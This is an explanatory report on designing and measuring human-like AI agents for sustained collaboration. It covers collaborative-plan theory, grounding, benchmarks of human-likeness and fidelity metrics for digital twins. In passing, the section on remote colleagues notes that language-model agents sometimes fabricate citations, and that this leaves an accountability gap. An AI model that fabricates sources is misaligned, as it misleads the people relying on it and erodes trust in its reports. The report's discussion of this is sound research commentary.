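# Human-like AI agents for sustained collaboration: what it means to capture human behaviour and when it is useful

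## What is a human-like AI agent, and what does long collaboration require of it?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions over many steps towards a goal. A human-like agent is one whose choices, errors, uncertainty and variation resemble those of people. This is different from being human-level, which means scoring as well as people on a task. Some designers want this likeness in an agent that learns a skill from people, works beside them or stays with one person as a partner for weeks or years. Others want an agent that predicts people well, even if it behaves quite differently from them. The two aims are easy to confuse because both usually start from records of what people did.

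Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the traditional view of an agent as a cycle in which the agent acts, observes how its surroundings change, revises its beliefs and decides what to do next. In this view, other people are just part of the surroundings. An agent that works with people needs to take into account that they have beliefs of their own and may change their next move because of what it has just done.

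Much current research on collaboration uses agents that run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, answer questions and make plans in ordinary language. Developers turn the model into an agent by letting it use software tools, keep notes and act again on the results. People call such agents human-like when they plan, adapt and respond to social cues. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) attributes these behaviours to the combination of the model, its setting and the feedback it gets. The same model could therefore seem quite human in one product and much less so in another.

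Three training methods recur in this report, and developers can combine them. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and over many trials comes to favour the actions that earn more. In behaviour cloning, it learns to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation and then takes that action. Because the agent is trained to match the person rather than to succeed at the task, an accurate clone of a bad driver drives badly. In self-play, the agent plays or works with copies of itself, so it needs no human data but learns to cope only with its own habits. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026) lists further training on human demonstrations and reinforcement learning from feedback among the ways researchers have tried to bring language-model agents closer to what people expect.

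### Three purposes

An agent that only learns from people may need them only briefly. Gal and Grosz describe work by Matthew E. Taylor and colleagues on simulated robot soccer, in which a person first showed the agent how to act in a new version of the task. Short demonstrations saved learning time and improved the agent's play. The teacher could then leave, and the trained agent did not have to play like the teacher.

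An agent that shares a task with a person has to deal with that person throughout. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Lens of Human-Human Collaboration*, rebuilt Shape Factory, a trading experiment from research on remote teams, replacing five of the original six people with language-model agents. Across two studies with 16 participants, they varied one feature of the interface at a time. Changing the means of communication changed how often people negotiated, how well the team performed and how much trust they reported. Sixteen participants are enough to show that the experimental platform works, but too few to establish much else.

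Sustained collaboration is difficult for an agent because the partnership changes over time. Gal and Grosz give the example of health care, where several providers look after one patient and a system that coordinates them may have to learn how they work together as those patterns shift. Ofra Amir and colleagues represented team members' influence on one another as a network and wrote an algorithm that picks out the information most relevant to each member. In a laboratory study, the algorithm led to higher productivity and lower perceived workload than standard approaches. But laboratory studies are short, and researchers in this field are often interested in longer partnerships than they can observe.

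### What makes collaboration more than interaction

In the research tradition Gal and Grosz describe, a shared overarching goal defines collaboration. They do not count a self-driving car and the people around it as a team because they have no such goal in common, even though the car has to anticipate other drivers and pedestrians and avoid getting in their way.

In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) worked out what partners commit to when they share a goal. In their main example, Kate makes the appetiser for a dinner, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together. Kate does not need to know the details of Dan's recipe, but their plans have to fit together, because they cannot both use the same pan at once. For the dessert, they need a single plan that they both know.

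On Grosz and Kraus's definition, a group has a collaborative plan for an action when its members

1. mutually believe in a recipe for it, at least a partial one, where a recipe is a set of smaller actions and constraints that together amount to doing the whole;
2. each intend that the whole action be done, and that their collaborators succeed in their parts;
3. have individual or joint plans for the smaller actions.

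The second requirement is the main one that distinguishes collaboration from a mere division of labour, and Grosz and Kraus use two kinds of intention to state it. An agent can *intend to* do only its own actions, and this intention commits it to working out how to do them and eventually to acting. It can *intend that* something be the case even when the action is someone else's. They write these as Int.To(G, α, …) and Int.Th(G, prop, …), where G is the agent, α an action and prop a proposition; the remaining terms give times and context. Kate intends to make the appetiser, and she intends that Dan be able to make the lasagne. The second intention does not directly make her act, but it stops her from adopting a conflicting plan and can lead her to form a new intention to do something, such as washing the pan Dan is waiting for.

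Grosz and Kraus show that agents built to this specification have the three properties that the philosopher Michael Bratman requires of shared cooperative activity: they respond to one another, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other in it. The account requires only the beliefs and intentions of individuals, not a group mind. This matters for teams of people and machines because, as Grosz and Kraus point out, a group mental state would seem to require someone to design all the members together, and the human members are not designed.

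The definition requires an agent to believe that it *can* succeed in anything it intends to do, whereas a real cook would accept a good chance of success. The paper acknowledges this weakness and says that a probability above some threshold would be preferable, but that there was no suitable way to compute one. It also presents its account as a specification for building agents, not as a complete description of how people collaborate. An agent could therefore satisfy every clause and still behave nothing like a person.

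All this depends on mutual belief, which takes continual work. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use the term "common ground" for what partners know and know that they share. Two people at a piano need it to settle on the same Mozart duet, and must update it moment by moment to keep time with each other. Clark and Brennan call adding to common ground "grounding". In a recorded conversation they use as an example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats the last words as a question, he confirms them, and only then does she answer no. Alan has not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara shows that she has understood it. A contribution thus has two phases, in which one person presents something and the other then gives evidence of having understood it.

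How much evidence of understanding people need depends on their purpose. They try to understand each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", so they repeat a telephone number back digit by digit but only nod at gossip. The evidence they need also depends on the medium. Saying "okay" takes almost no effort face to face, but when two people are typing to each other, an "okay" is hard to time and may interrupt. Typed conversation lacks shared surroundings, glances and tone of voice, although it leaves a record that both people can reread.

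Chatting with a language-model agent is close to the typed case. However, people treat a relevant reply as good evidence that their partner has understood them, and language models are very good at producing relevant replies. A fluent answer may therefore persuade a person that common ground exists even though the agent has misread the request.

### Three abilities behind long partnerships

Grosz and Kraus, like Clark and Brennan, mostly explain single undertakings, such as a dinner or a conversation. In *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, a 2026 review, Collins, Wong and colleagues ask what lets a collaboration, such as that of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, last for years. They single out the ability to understand the other's mind, to adapt communication to the partner and to act together. Cognitive scientists have formal models of all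 three. These models work on short episodes, largely because the researcher lists the possible goals or phrases in advance and defines success as finishing one task efficiently.

Models of how people understand other minds generally reason backwards from actions. They start from the assumption that people act sensibly given what they want and believe, and then look for the wants and beliefs that would make the observed actions likely. In the simplest case this is Bayes' rule:

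P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

If a colleague walks past the nearest café to reach another one, the second factor may reveal little about their goal, but the first makes it more likely that they meant to go to the farther café. Over a long collaboration, the reasoning becomes nested. A mentor who wants to help a junior colleague without embarrassing them has to think about how the colleague will interpret the help. Considerations that nobody could have listed at the start also keep arising. Doing the full calculation would take far more time and memory than people have. Collins and colleagues suggest that people get by with small, provisional theories of a partner, with just enough detail for the situation, and revise them as they go.

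For communication, the review discusses the Rational Speech Acts framework, in which a speaker chooses words by working out how the listener will interpret them. Suppose a table holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and someone asks for "the blue one". A listener can reason that a speaker who wanted the circle would have said "circle", and so reaches for the blue square. The method works well with three objects and four words, but most models of this kind need such a fixed list, and they do not generally explain how close collaborators invent their own vocabulary. Collins and colleagues suggest combining these models with language models, which can handle open-ended language, and drawing on work on how people create new concepts and then name them.

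One model of acting together is Bayesian Delegation, in which each partner infers which part of a job the other has taken on, so that they neither duplicate work nor block each other. It leaves out most of the reasons people stay in a partnership. They may stay because the arrangement feels fair, because they keep learning from the other person or enjoy teaching them, or because the work is fun. Some recent models include a single consideration of this kind, such as sparing someone embarrassment or predicting whether a game will be enjoyable. But each model covers a small set of actions, while a real partnership involves many such considerations at once.

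Practice with language-model agents has a similar short-term bias. *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, a 2025 position paper, objects that developers build and evaluate agents mainly for completing a task in one go, although people's goals are often vague at first and change along the way. He and Lim (2026), in *From Control to Foresight*, describe users who approve or correct one action at a time and must guess the later consequences. *Humans' ALMANAC*, from June 2026, finds that agents in many current collaborations respond to instructions without actively inferring what their partner intends. One remedy is to treat the unit of work as an activity that continues across sessions. *Human Agent Framework* (2025) draws this idea from older theories and proposes an explicit record of the joint process that both person and agent can reshape.

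### Thought partners and remote colleagues

A thought partner is an AI system meant to reason together with a person, as a colleague would. Collins and colleagues take the term from a 2024 work that sets three conditions. The system must understand the person, including their goals and the limits of what they know. The person must understand the system well enough to anticipate what it will do and know when to rely on it. And both must understand the world well enough to have common ground about the problem at hand.

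None of these conditions requires the system to behave like a person. The first requires a good model of people, which an agent can use while acting quite differently from them. The second is the best reason to make an agent human-like, since people have a lifetime's practice at predicting other people, though a wholly predictable partner may have little to add.

Collins and colleagues also ask whether an agent that met these conditions would count as a "partner". People may adapt their language and plans to each other because they take the other to be a person, with a mind worth understanding, who has chosen to keep collaborating. If so, people could still treat an agent that met all three conditions as an instrument. Collins and colleagues leave the question open, but researchers can test part of it by observing whether people make these adjustments for an agent over time.

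In *From Human-Human Collaboration to Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), Yao, Chen and colleagues propose designing and studying language-model agents as remote human collaborators, an idea they first put forward in 2025. The case for it follows closely from Clark and Brennan. Someone who works with a distant colleague communicates through text or voice, shares no physical surroundings with them and has to spell out what people in an office could see at a glance. Someone who works with an agent is in much the same position. The analogy lets designers draw on decades of research on distributed teams, which found, for instance, that text is worse than video for conveying ambiguity and building consensus, and that people misjudge what a distant partner knows. Remedies from that research carry over fairly directly to agents, which can acknowledge messages promptly, display what they are doing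 and give reasons for their plans. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an agent should also signal how reliable it is on the particular task.

Yao and colleagues propose a research agenda, and they call the analogy a heuristic, not a perfect mapping. An agent could have some advantages over a remote colleague, such as a lasting memory that records where each item came from. But it has no lived experience to draw on, and it fails in ways that experience with colleagues does not prepare people for, such as fabricating a citation. A manager can hold a colleague to account for a fabricated citation, but an agent has no social standing to lose, and Yao and colleagues treat accountability as a problem that designers still have to solve.

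## What does it mean for an agent to capture human behaviour?

Suppose a research institute wants an agent to review draft reports as a colleague would. It has ten human reviewers and several years of their marks and comments. An agent that "captures" how these people work might give each draft roughly the average of the marks they would give it. It might instead raise the objections that one of them, Anna, would raise, or just write to authors in her friendly tone. An agent can do one of these well and fail at the others, so the institute learns very little from hearing that an agent is human-like unless it also hears in what respect.

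### Human-like and human-level

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins et al., 2025) points out that a system can be human-level without being human-like, and human-like even if it scores lower than people. An agent that finds as many faults in a draft as Anna does is human-level at reviewing. But the two make different errors if Anna gets careless towards the end of a long draft and the agent overlooks faults in tables.

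The same model can make some mistakes that people make and others that they don't. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments from 2024 on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. When researchers asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in written text. A person who can count to 30 has no such trouble with 29. But when GPT-4 estimated the probabilities of related events, its estimates were inconsistent with each other in much the same way as people's are.

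Agents can also match people's scores while working differently. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared 97 people with agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 short tasks, mostly from psychology. On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. The researchers then trained a classifier on how each participant worked, such as the order of their clicks or whether they stayed with a choice after losing. On those 13 tasks, it distinguished people from agents with an average AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using scores alone gave an AUC of 0.55. Some of the difference may come from the set-up, since the agents saw still screenshots and separate software carried out their clicks. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human,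 a company that verifies that users are people, so they have a commercial interest in finding such differences.

### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which researchers can describe any system that processes information. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the problem and what steps it takes to solve it. The implementation level covers the physical machinery. Ku and colleagues illustrate the first two levels with birds. Aerodynamics defines the problem of flight for all birds, but different species solve it with different patterns of flapping and soaring. Muscles and feathers would belong to the implementation level.

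Anna and the agent may both be trying to find anything that would mislead a reader. Anna reads from the beginning and goes back when she gets lost, whereas the agent may compare each paragraph with patterns it has learned from millions of documents. The agent also runs on computer chips rather than neurons. Ying and colleagues point out that a machine can be human-like at one of these levels but not the others.

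They themselves study behaviour, which they match most closely to the computational level, but the match is loose. Ku and colleagues list error patterns and reaction times among the evidence for the *algorithmic* level, because two systems that solve the same problem by different methods tend to make different errors. If Anna and the agent kept missing the same faults, that would be some evidence that they read in similar ways. The counting errors, meanwhile, are evidence about the problem a language model learns to solve in training, which is predicting the next piece of text.

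### Block's argument

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine to argue that an agent could always give sensible replies without thinking.

Block imagines a machine that stores every conversation short enough to type in an hour in which at least one side's replies are sensible. The number of such conversations is finite, so a large enough team of programmers could list them, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine will always have a sensible reply, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concludes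 that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what intelligence *is*. This is his reply to the objection that nobody could build it. He considers a rough estimate of 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes a different step in his argument. It argues that the problem is the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

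Block accepts that a machine could think without working as people do. He imagines Martians who behave just like us but have a very different psychology, and says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. He rules out one kind of process, merely replaying someone else's thinking. Language-model agents do not look up stored conversations, so his argument does not show that they cannot think. It does imply that even a perfect match in behaviour would not settle whether they do.

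A similar machine that stored every possible draft with Anna's comments on it would serve the institute very well, at least until a draft discussed something that happened after the programmers had finished. Block anticipates this objection too, and answers that a system can be intelligent without knowing about recent events. That is a fair answer about intelligence, but a reviewer that never learned about new events would not be useful for long.

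### What an agent might match

People who build AI products also use the word "humanlikeness" inconsistently. Participants in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) associated it with fluent language, tone, back-and-forth conversation and even typical human mistakes. It is more useful for the institute to ask which aspects of an agent someone would compare with which aspects of human behaviour.

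The average is the easiest thing to match. If the ten reviewers mark a draft out of 100, the agent has to come close to their mean mark, which it can do without knowing anything about any of them. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, looked at studies in which language models predicted how particular people would answer questions. In one, GPT-4.1 received a detailed description of each of about 1,700 people, and its average answers to 133 questions correlated at 0.77 with the human averages. But in all four datasets they examined, guessing the human average for each question predicted individuals' answers better than the language model did.

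The average also hides disagreement. If five reviewers give a draft 40 and five give it 80, an agent that always answers 60 has the right average but matches none of the reviewers. An author who wants to know whether a report will divide its readers needs the spread of scores, and current models tend to reproduce such spreads poorly. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that general-purpose models were better at predicting the population mean but understated how much people vary. Models trained specifically on behavioural data preserved more of the variation but were often worse at predicting individuals. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports an extreme case in which three frontier models showed no variation among the simulated participants within each condition of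 one experiment. The paper attributes this to the later stages of training, which teach models to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

Matching an individual is harder still. Suppose an agent predicts marks for all ten reviewers, and someone swaps Anna's predictions with Ben's. The average and the spread stay the same, but the agent is now wrong about both reviewers. Ahn and colleagues therefore looked at how far each person's answer was from the average answer to the same question. GPT-4.1's predictions accounted for only 4.4% of the variation in these differences.

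The rest is only partly noise from people answering the same question differently on different occasions. In a dataset where about 2,000 people answered the same questions roughly four weeks apart, 61% of the variation was stable. Most of this stable variation concerned how a person answered particular questions, and only a little came from a general tendency to answer high or low. Such patterns are harder to learn than general tendencies. For example, it is much harder to learn that Anna forgives a dull introduction but never an unlabelled axis than to learn that she marks harshly. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-by-question pattern, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

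In the same study, fine-tuning (further training) GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers brought it closer to one target and further from another. The typical spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the predictions captured less than half as much of the question-by-question pattern as before. Anyone who checked only the spread would have thought the model had become more human-like, even though it had become a worse stand-in for Anna.

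Errors and hesitation need separate checks, even for one person. The agent might miss as many faults as Anna and still miss different ones. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) checks for such differences by sorting answers to a reasoning test into correct, intuitive (the tempting wrong answer), other and missing. For hesitation, Ying and colleagues give the example of The Dress, a photograph in which people see different colours. Pooling their answers makes people look unsure, although each person is quite certain of what they see. So the institute could not learn how confident Anna is by measuring how much her colleagues disagree.

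People also change their behaviour as they go, so a model can predict their choices well without acting like them. For example, a game might have two options, one paying off 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds switching without warning halfway through. A model that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice will be right most of the time. But if it plays the game itself, it will keep choosing the same option long after the switch.

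In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this problem in Centaur. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 further trained on over 10 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. In the switching game, the choices to be predicted came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from people. Centaur predicted them better than ordinary Llama did but adapted less well when it played alone, and in some runs it never adapted. A second game used data from people, who explore more when they have more turns left. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model did, but it did not show this pattern when it played alone. Similarly, an agent that can guess Anna's tenth comment from her first nine may be unable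 to review a draft as she would.

Over months, Anna may also lose patience with a repeated mistake or learn an author's habits. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) compared six ways of simulating people's activities with records from a real office. On all 13 measures that compared distributions, the simulations looked more accurate when the researchers averaged across everyone before comparing them with the records. A simulation could therefore produce a realistic average day while getting individual routines wrong.

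An agent can have a human outward manner, such as a human tone or claims of feeling, without any of this. Block describes a program of about 200 lines by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to key words such as "father" with stock questions. It understood nothing, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Researchers have since catalogued many human-like behaviours, with 17 in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) alone. A human manner is not always welcome. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), people who had written with a human-like agent generally regarded it as a tool and said that tools did not need to seem human.

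### What nine benchmarks measured

Developers often support claims of human-likeness with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with official answers. Ying and colleagues tested only people, using 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks covering moral judgement, humour, social understanding and similar abilities. They recruited 117 participants online, who completed 2,685 trials. Participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they agreed with an option, then rated their confidence on a second slider. The researchers converted the slider positions into choices and counted how often these matched the official answer.

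| Benchmark task | Answer options | Trials | Agreement with official answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social support | 3 | 330 | 45% |
| Ambiguous stories | 4 | 120 | 53% |
| Social situations (Social IQA) | 3 | 180 | 68% |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 330 | 72% |
| Irony | 2 | 270 | 73% |
| Fantasy reasoning | 2 | 210 | 73% |
| Dark humour | 2 | 660 | 73% |
| Beliefs and actions (BigToM) | 2 | 285 | 82% |
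| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 300 | 88% |

The average across the nine tasks was 69.7%. The 45% for social support is poor, but it is above chance, because the paper's appendix lists three possible answers (unsupportive, neutral and supportive) and guessing would score about 33%. Ying and colleagues describe it as below chance because they treat the task as having two choices, in which case guessing would score 50%. People gave one of the task's sentences, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, while the official answer was "unsupportive".

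On these questions, a model that answered like a randomly chosen participant would score about 70%, and a model with a perfect score would disagree with participants about 30% of the time. A high score therefore shows agreement with whoever wrote the official answers. That may still be a good sign when a question has a correct answer, as questions about what a character in a story believes often do, but it means much less when the question is whether a joke is dark or an act is permissible.

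Even with better official answers, a single label would leave out much of how people judge these questions. Many participants placed the slider somewhere in the middle and reported high confidence, for example when they judged a remark to be somewhat supportive. On some questions about irony and fantasy, participants split into two groups, each confident in a different answer. Ying and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims a model is human-like compare it with the full range of people's answers, including these degrees of belief.

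Their own data are rather sparse for that purpose, with about ten responses per question on average and only four for the ambiguous stories. Some of the disagreement may also come from badly worded questions. The authors acknowledge that people can disagree because they read a question differently, which is weak evidence about the ability the question is supposed to test.

### A framework for systems that imitate people

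Benchmarks cannot tell the institute whether it *should* imitate Anna. *AI Automatons* (2025), by Alexandra Olteanu and colleagues, offers a framework for that decision. The title is their name for AI systems that developers build to appear or act like people, or that others believe do so. The framework deals with what developers intend, and leaves aside whether the systems succeed. It has four main axes, which for the draft reviewer would raise questions such as these:

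- **Scope:** does the agent imitate Anna, the ten reviewers as a group or a colleague in general?
- **Uses:** does it replace Anna while she is on leave, or let authors rehearse before she reads their drafts?
- **Control:** who decides what it may do in her name, and can she have it switched off?
- **Impacts:** what happens to Anna's job and reputation, and to authors who think they are hearing from her?

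The framework also separates form from content. An agent could copy Anna's phrasing while making objections she would never make, or make her objections in a mechanical style. The framework further distinguishes agents by how closely they imitate their target (fidelity), how specific the target is, how much of the person they cover, whether they adapt, and how far they aim at a general impression of humanness. The institute may need only a convincing copy of Anna's views on statistics. Copying her jokes as well would add some of the risks of impersonation without improving the reviews.

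### Is matching behaviour enough for collaboration?

The main reason to hold that behaviour is enough is that an author who sends a draft to Anna sees only her comments, never the thinking behind them. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes as an opponent, thought that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language, we could say it knew the language as rightly as we say a person does, however different its mechanism. Namazova and colleagues make a more practical argument about simulating people in experiments. They compare this to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and is extremely useful even though it does not model the physical process by which they fold. A simulated person could likewise be useful without thinking as people do, as long as it behaved realistically. They criticise Centaur for failing to behave realistically.

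Other critics object that Centaur lacks a human-like process. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought and could in principle model any behavioural data, including data that did not come from humans. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur reproduces the mix of strategies people use in one decision task but departs significantly from the constraints that theories of human learning propose. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they matter less to someone who just wants a good review.

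Process starts to matter to that person when the situation changes. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) divides the input to a model like Centaur into the task instructions, the material for each trial, the feedback and the participant's past choices. Removing each part in turn can show whether the model uses the instructions at all or relies on the past choices as a shortcut. A reviewing agent that relied on such a shortcut might predict Anna's comments very well for years, but keep criticising the prose when the institute asks for a quick check of the facts.

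There is some evidence that a more human-like process helps in unfamiliar conditions. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) adjusted vision models to represent similarities between things more as people do, and the models generalised better and became more robust. Vision tasks are very different from reviewing reports, though. It is also hard to train a model to follow a human-like process that carries over to new tasks. Rmus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 models to match measured features of how people work through a task, as well as their individual choices. These models came closer to people than models trained only on the choices, but the advantage largely disappeared on a task they had not been trained for.

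The two views are closer than they look. Block's machine is by definition ready for every possible conversation, so its inner workings make no difference to the person typing. Developers test a real agent on only a small sample of the situations it will meet, and use what they know about its process to guess how it will behave in the rest. If the institute's drafts all follow one template, the institute can check the agent's comments against Anna's without worrying much about how the agent produces them. If the institute expects to use the agent for years, on new subjects and new kinds of report, old drafts can test only part of the job.

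## How is an agent's fidelity to human behaviour measured?

Suppose 60 people out of 100 answer yes to a question and 40 answer no, and a researcher builds 100 agents, one to stand in for each person. If every agent says yes, the agents match 60 people. If each agent instead answers at random, with a 60% chance of saying yes, it has a 60% chance of matching a person who said yes and a 40% chance of matching a person who said no. On average the agents then match

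0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

or 52 people out of 100. The random agents are worse at matching individuals, but apart from chance they reproduce the population exactly. The agents that always say yes match more individuals, yet they portray a population in which nobody disagrees.

Behavioural fidelity is how closely an agent's behaviour matches measured human behaviour. The example shows that it depends on the measure used. It also shows why a score needs a baseline, since an agent can match 60% of people without information about any of them.

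### Agreement with individuals

The simplest measure is the share of answers or actions on which an agent matches the person it stands for:

accuracy = matching answers / all answers

Chess researchers use this measure when they count how often a model picks the move a person played. It is too strict for ratings, where answering 6 instead of 5 is only a small error. For ratings, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used

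accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the agent's and the person's answers) / (range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, answering 6 instead of 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

They also calculated the correlation between people's answers to a question (h) and the agents' answers (a):

r = covariance(h, a) / (SD of h × SD of a)

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Correlation shows whether the agents capture differences between people. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar backgrounds rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Agents that answer 3 for both are off by one point each time. Agents that answer 3 and 5 are too, but they match the difference between the two people, so their correlation is much better.

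Gupta (2026) reported in a September article for Science News, *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on. A digital twin is a simulated participant built from data about one real person. Peng and colleagues reached the same conclusion after 19 new studies with 1,784 people, each of whom had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The researchers gave all of each person's earlier answers to GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, and asked it to respond to the new studies as that person would. They then compared the results with those of simpler methods.

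| What the predictions used | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 with all earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Several hundred answers about a person added almost nothing to the accuracy achieved with only facts such as age, income and political party, so the accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it looks. The answers did improve the correlation, but only to 0.20, which is weak. The twins' answers were also closer to those of GPT-4.1 with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better. The highest correlation in any set-up was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

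Correlations can also mislead if researchers calculate them across questions for one person instead of across people for one question. For example, almost everyone rates holidays above tax returns, so the answers of an agent that reproduces this preference will correlate well with any individual's answers, even if the agent has captured nothing particular to that person.

### Correcting for how often people repeat their own answers

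People do not always give the same answer twice, so it is unfair to expect an agent to match them every time. Researchers therefore ask people the same questions again, often two weeks later, and divide:

normalised accuracy = agent's accuracy / people's agreement with their own earlier answers

This correction is reasonable, but it also raises the scores of baselines. If the 100 people in the opening example repeat their answers 80% of the time, the agents that always say yes have a normalised accuracy of 60/80, or 75%.

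The best-known figure of this kind is 85%, from the first version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this means the agents were 85% as accurate as people reproducing their own answers, not that the agents were right 85% of the time. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the data behind the twins in Peng and colleagues' study, similarly reported 87% of the retest benchmark. Despite that score, the same twins barely beat demographics on new questions.

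A more informative calculation first subtracts what a method with no personal information achieves:

share of the gap closed = (agent's accuracy − baseline) / (retest agreement − baseline)

Park and colleagues' results show how much difference this makes. In 2024 an AI voice interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. They also completed the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality questionnaire, five economic games with real money and five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. For the study's late-2026 revision, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different parts of this material, withholding the answers it had to predict, and had it answer 150 survey questions as each person. The last two columns below show the results of applying the two formulas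 to the study's accuracy figures, with the most common answer as the baseline.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

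The interviews clearly helped, but a normalised accuracy of 87% corresponds to only half of the possible improvement over giving everyone the most common answer. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, so a small part of the material provided most of the benefit.

Retest agreement is a benchmark that an agent can exceed. If someone says yes to a question nine times out of ten, two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but an agent that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. The agent needs no special insight to do this, because it simply leaves out the random variation in the person's answers.

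Park and colleagues' results are much more encouraging than those of Peng and colleagues, but the accuracy figures are not comparable. Park and colleagues counted exact matches, for which random guessing scores 35%, while Peng and colleagues gave credit for near misses. Park and colleagues did repeat one of Peng and colleagues' checks, which compares how often a simulation agrees with a generic simulation and with the actual person. Simulations given only demographics agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Simulations given interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

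The newer model may explain some of the difference, but the rest probably comes from how closely the questions resembled the material the model had about each person. Park and colleagues mostly predicted social attitudes from other social attitudes and from an interview about the person's life, whereas Peng and colleagues used new studies on subjects as varied as luxury goods and hiring algorithms. In Park and colleagues' economic games, which had little to do with the interviews, extra information did not help. The simulations' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. Several of the authors have a stake in companies that simulate people, although the data collection predates those companies.

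### Distance between distributions

Someone who wants to know how a whole group will respond can ignore who gave which answer and compare the two sets of answers as distributions. A common measure is Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the distribution of people's answers and Q that of the agents' answers, the first step is to take the distribution halfway between them, M = (P + Q)/2. The divergence is the average distance of P and Q from M:

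JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / M(x)]

The sum runs over the possible answers x. In the opening example, P is 60% yes and 40% no. For agents that always say yes, Q is 100% yes, so M is 80% yes and 20% no. Then KL(P‖M) = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.2) = 0.15 and KL(Q‖M) = log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32. The divergence is their average, about 0.24. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. Some researchers use another base or take the square root, so it is safest to compare values only within a study.

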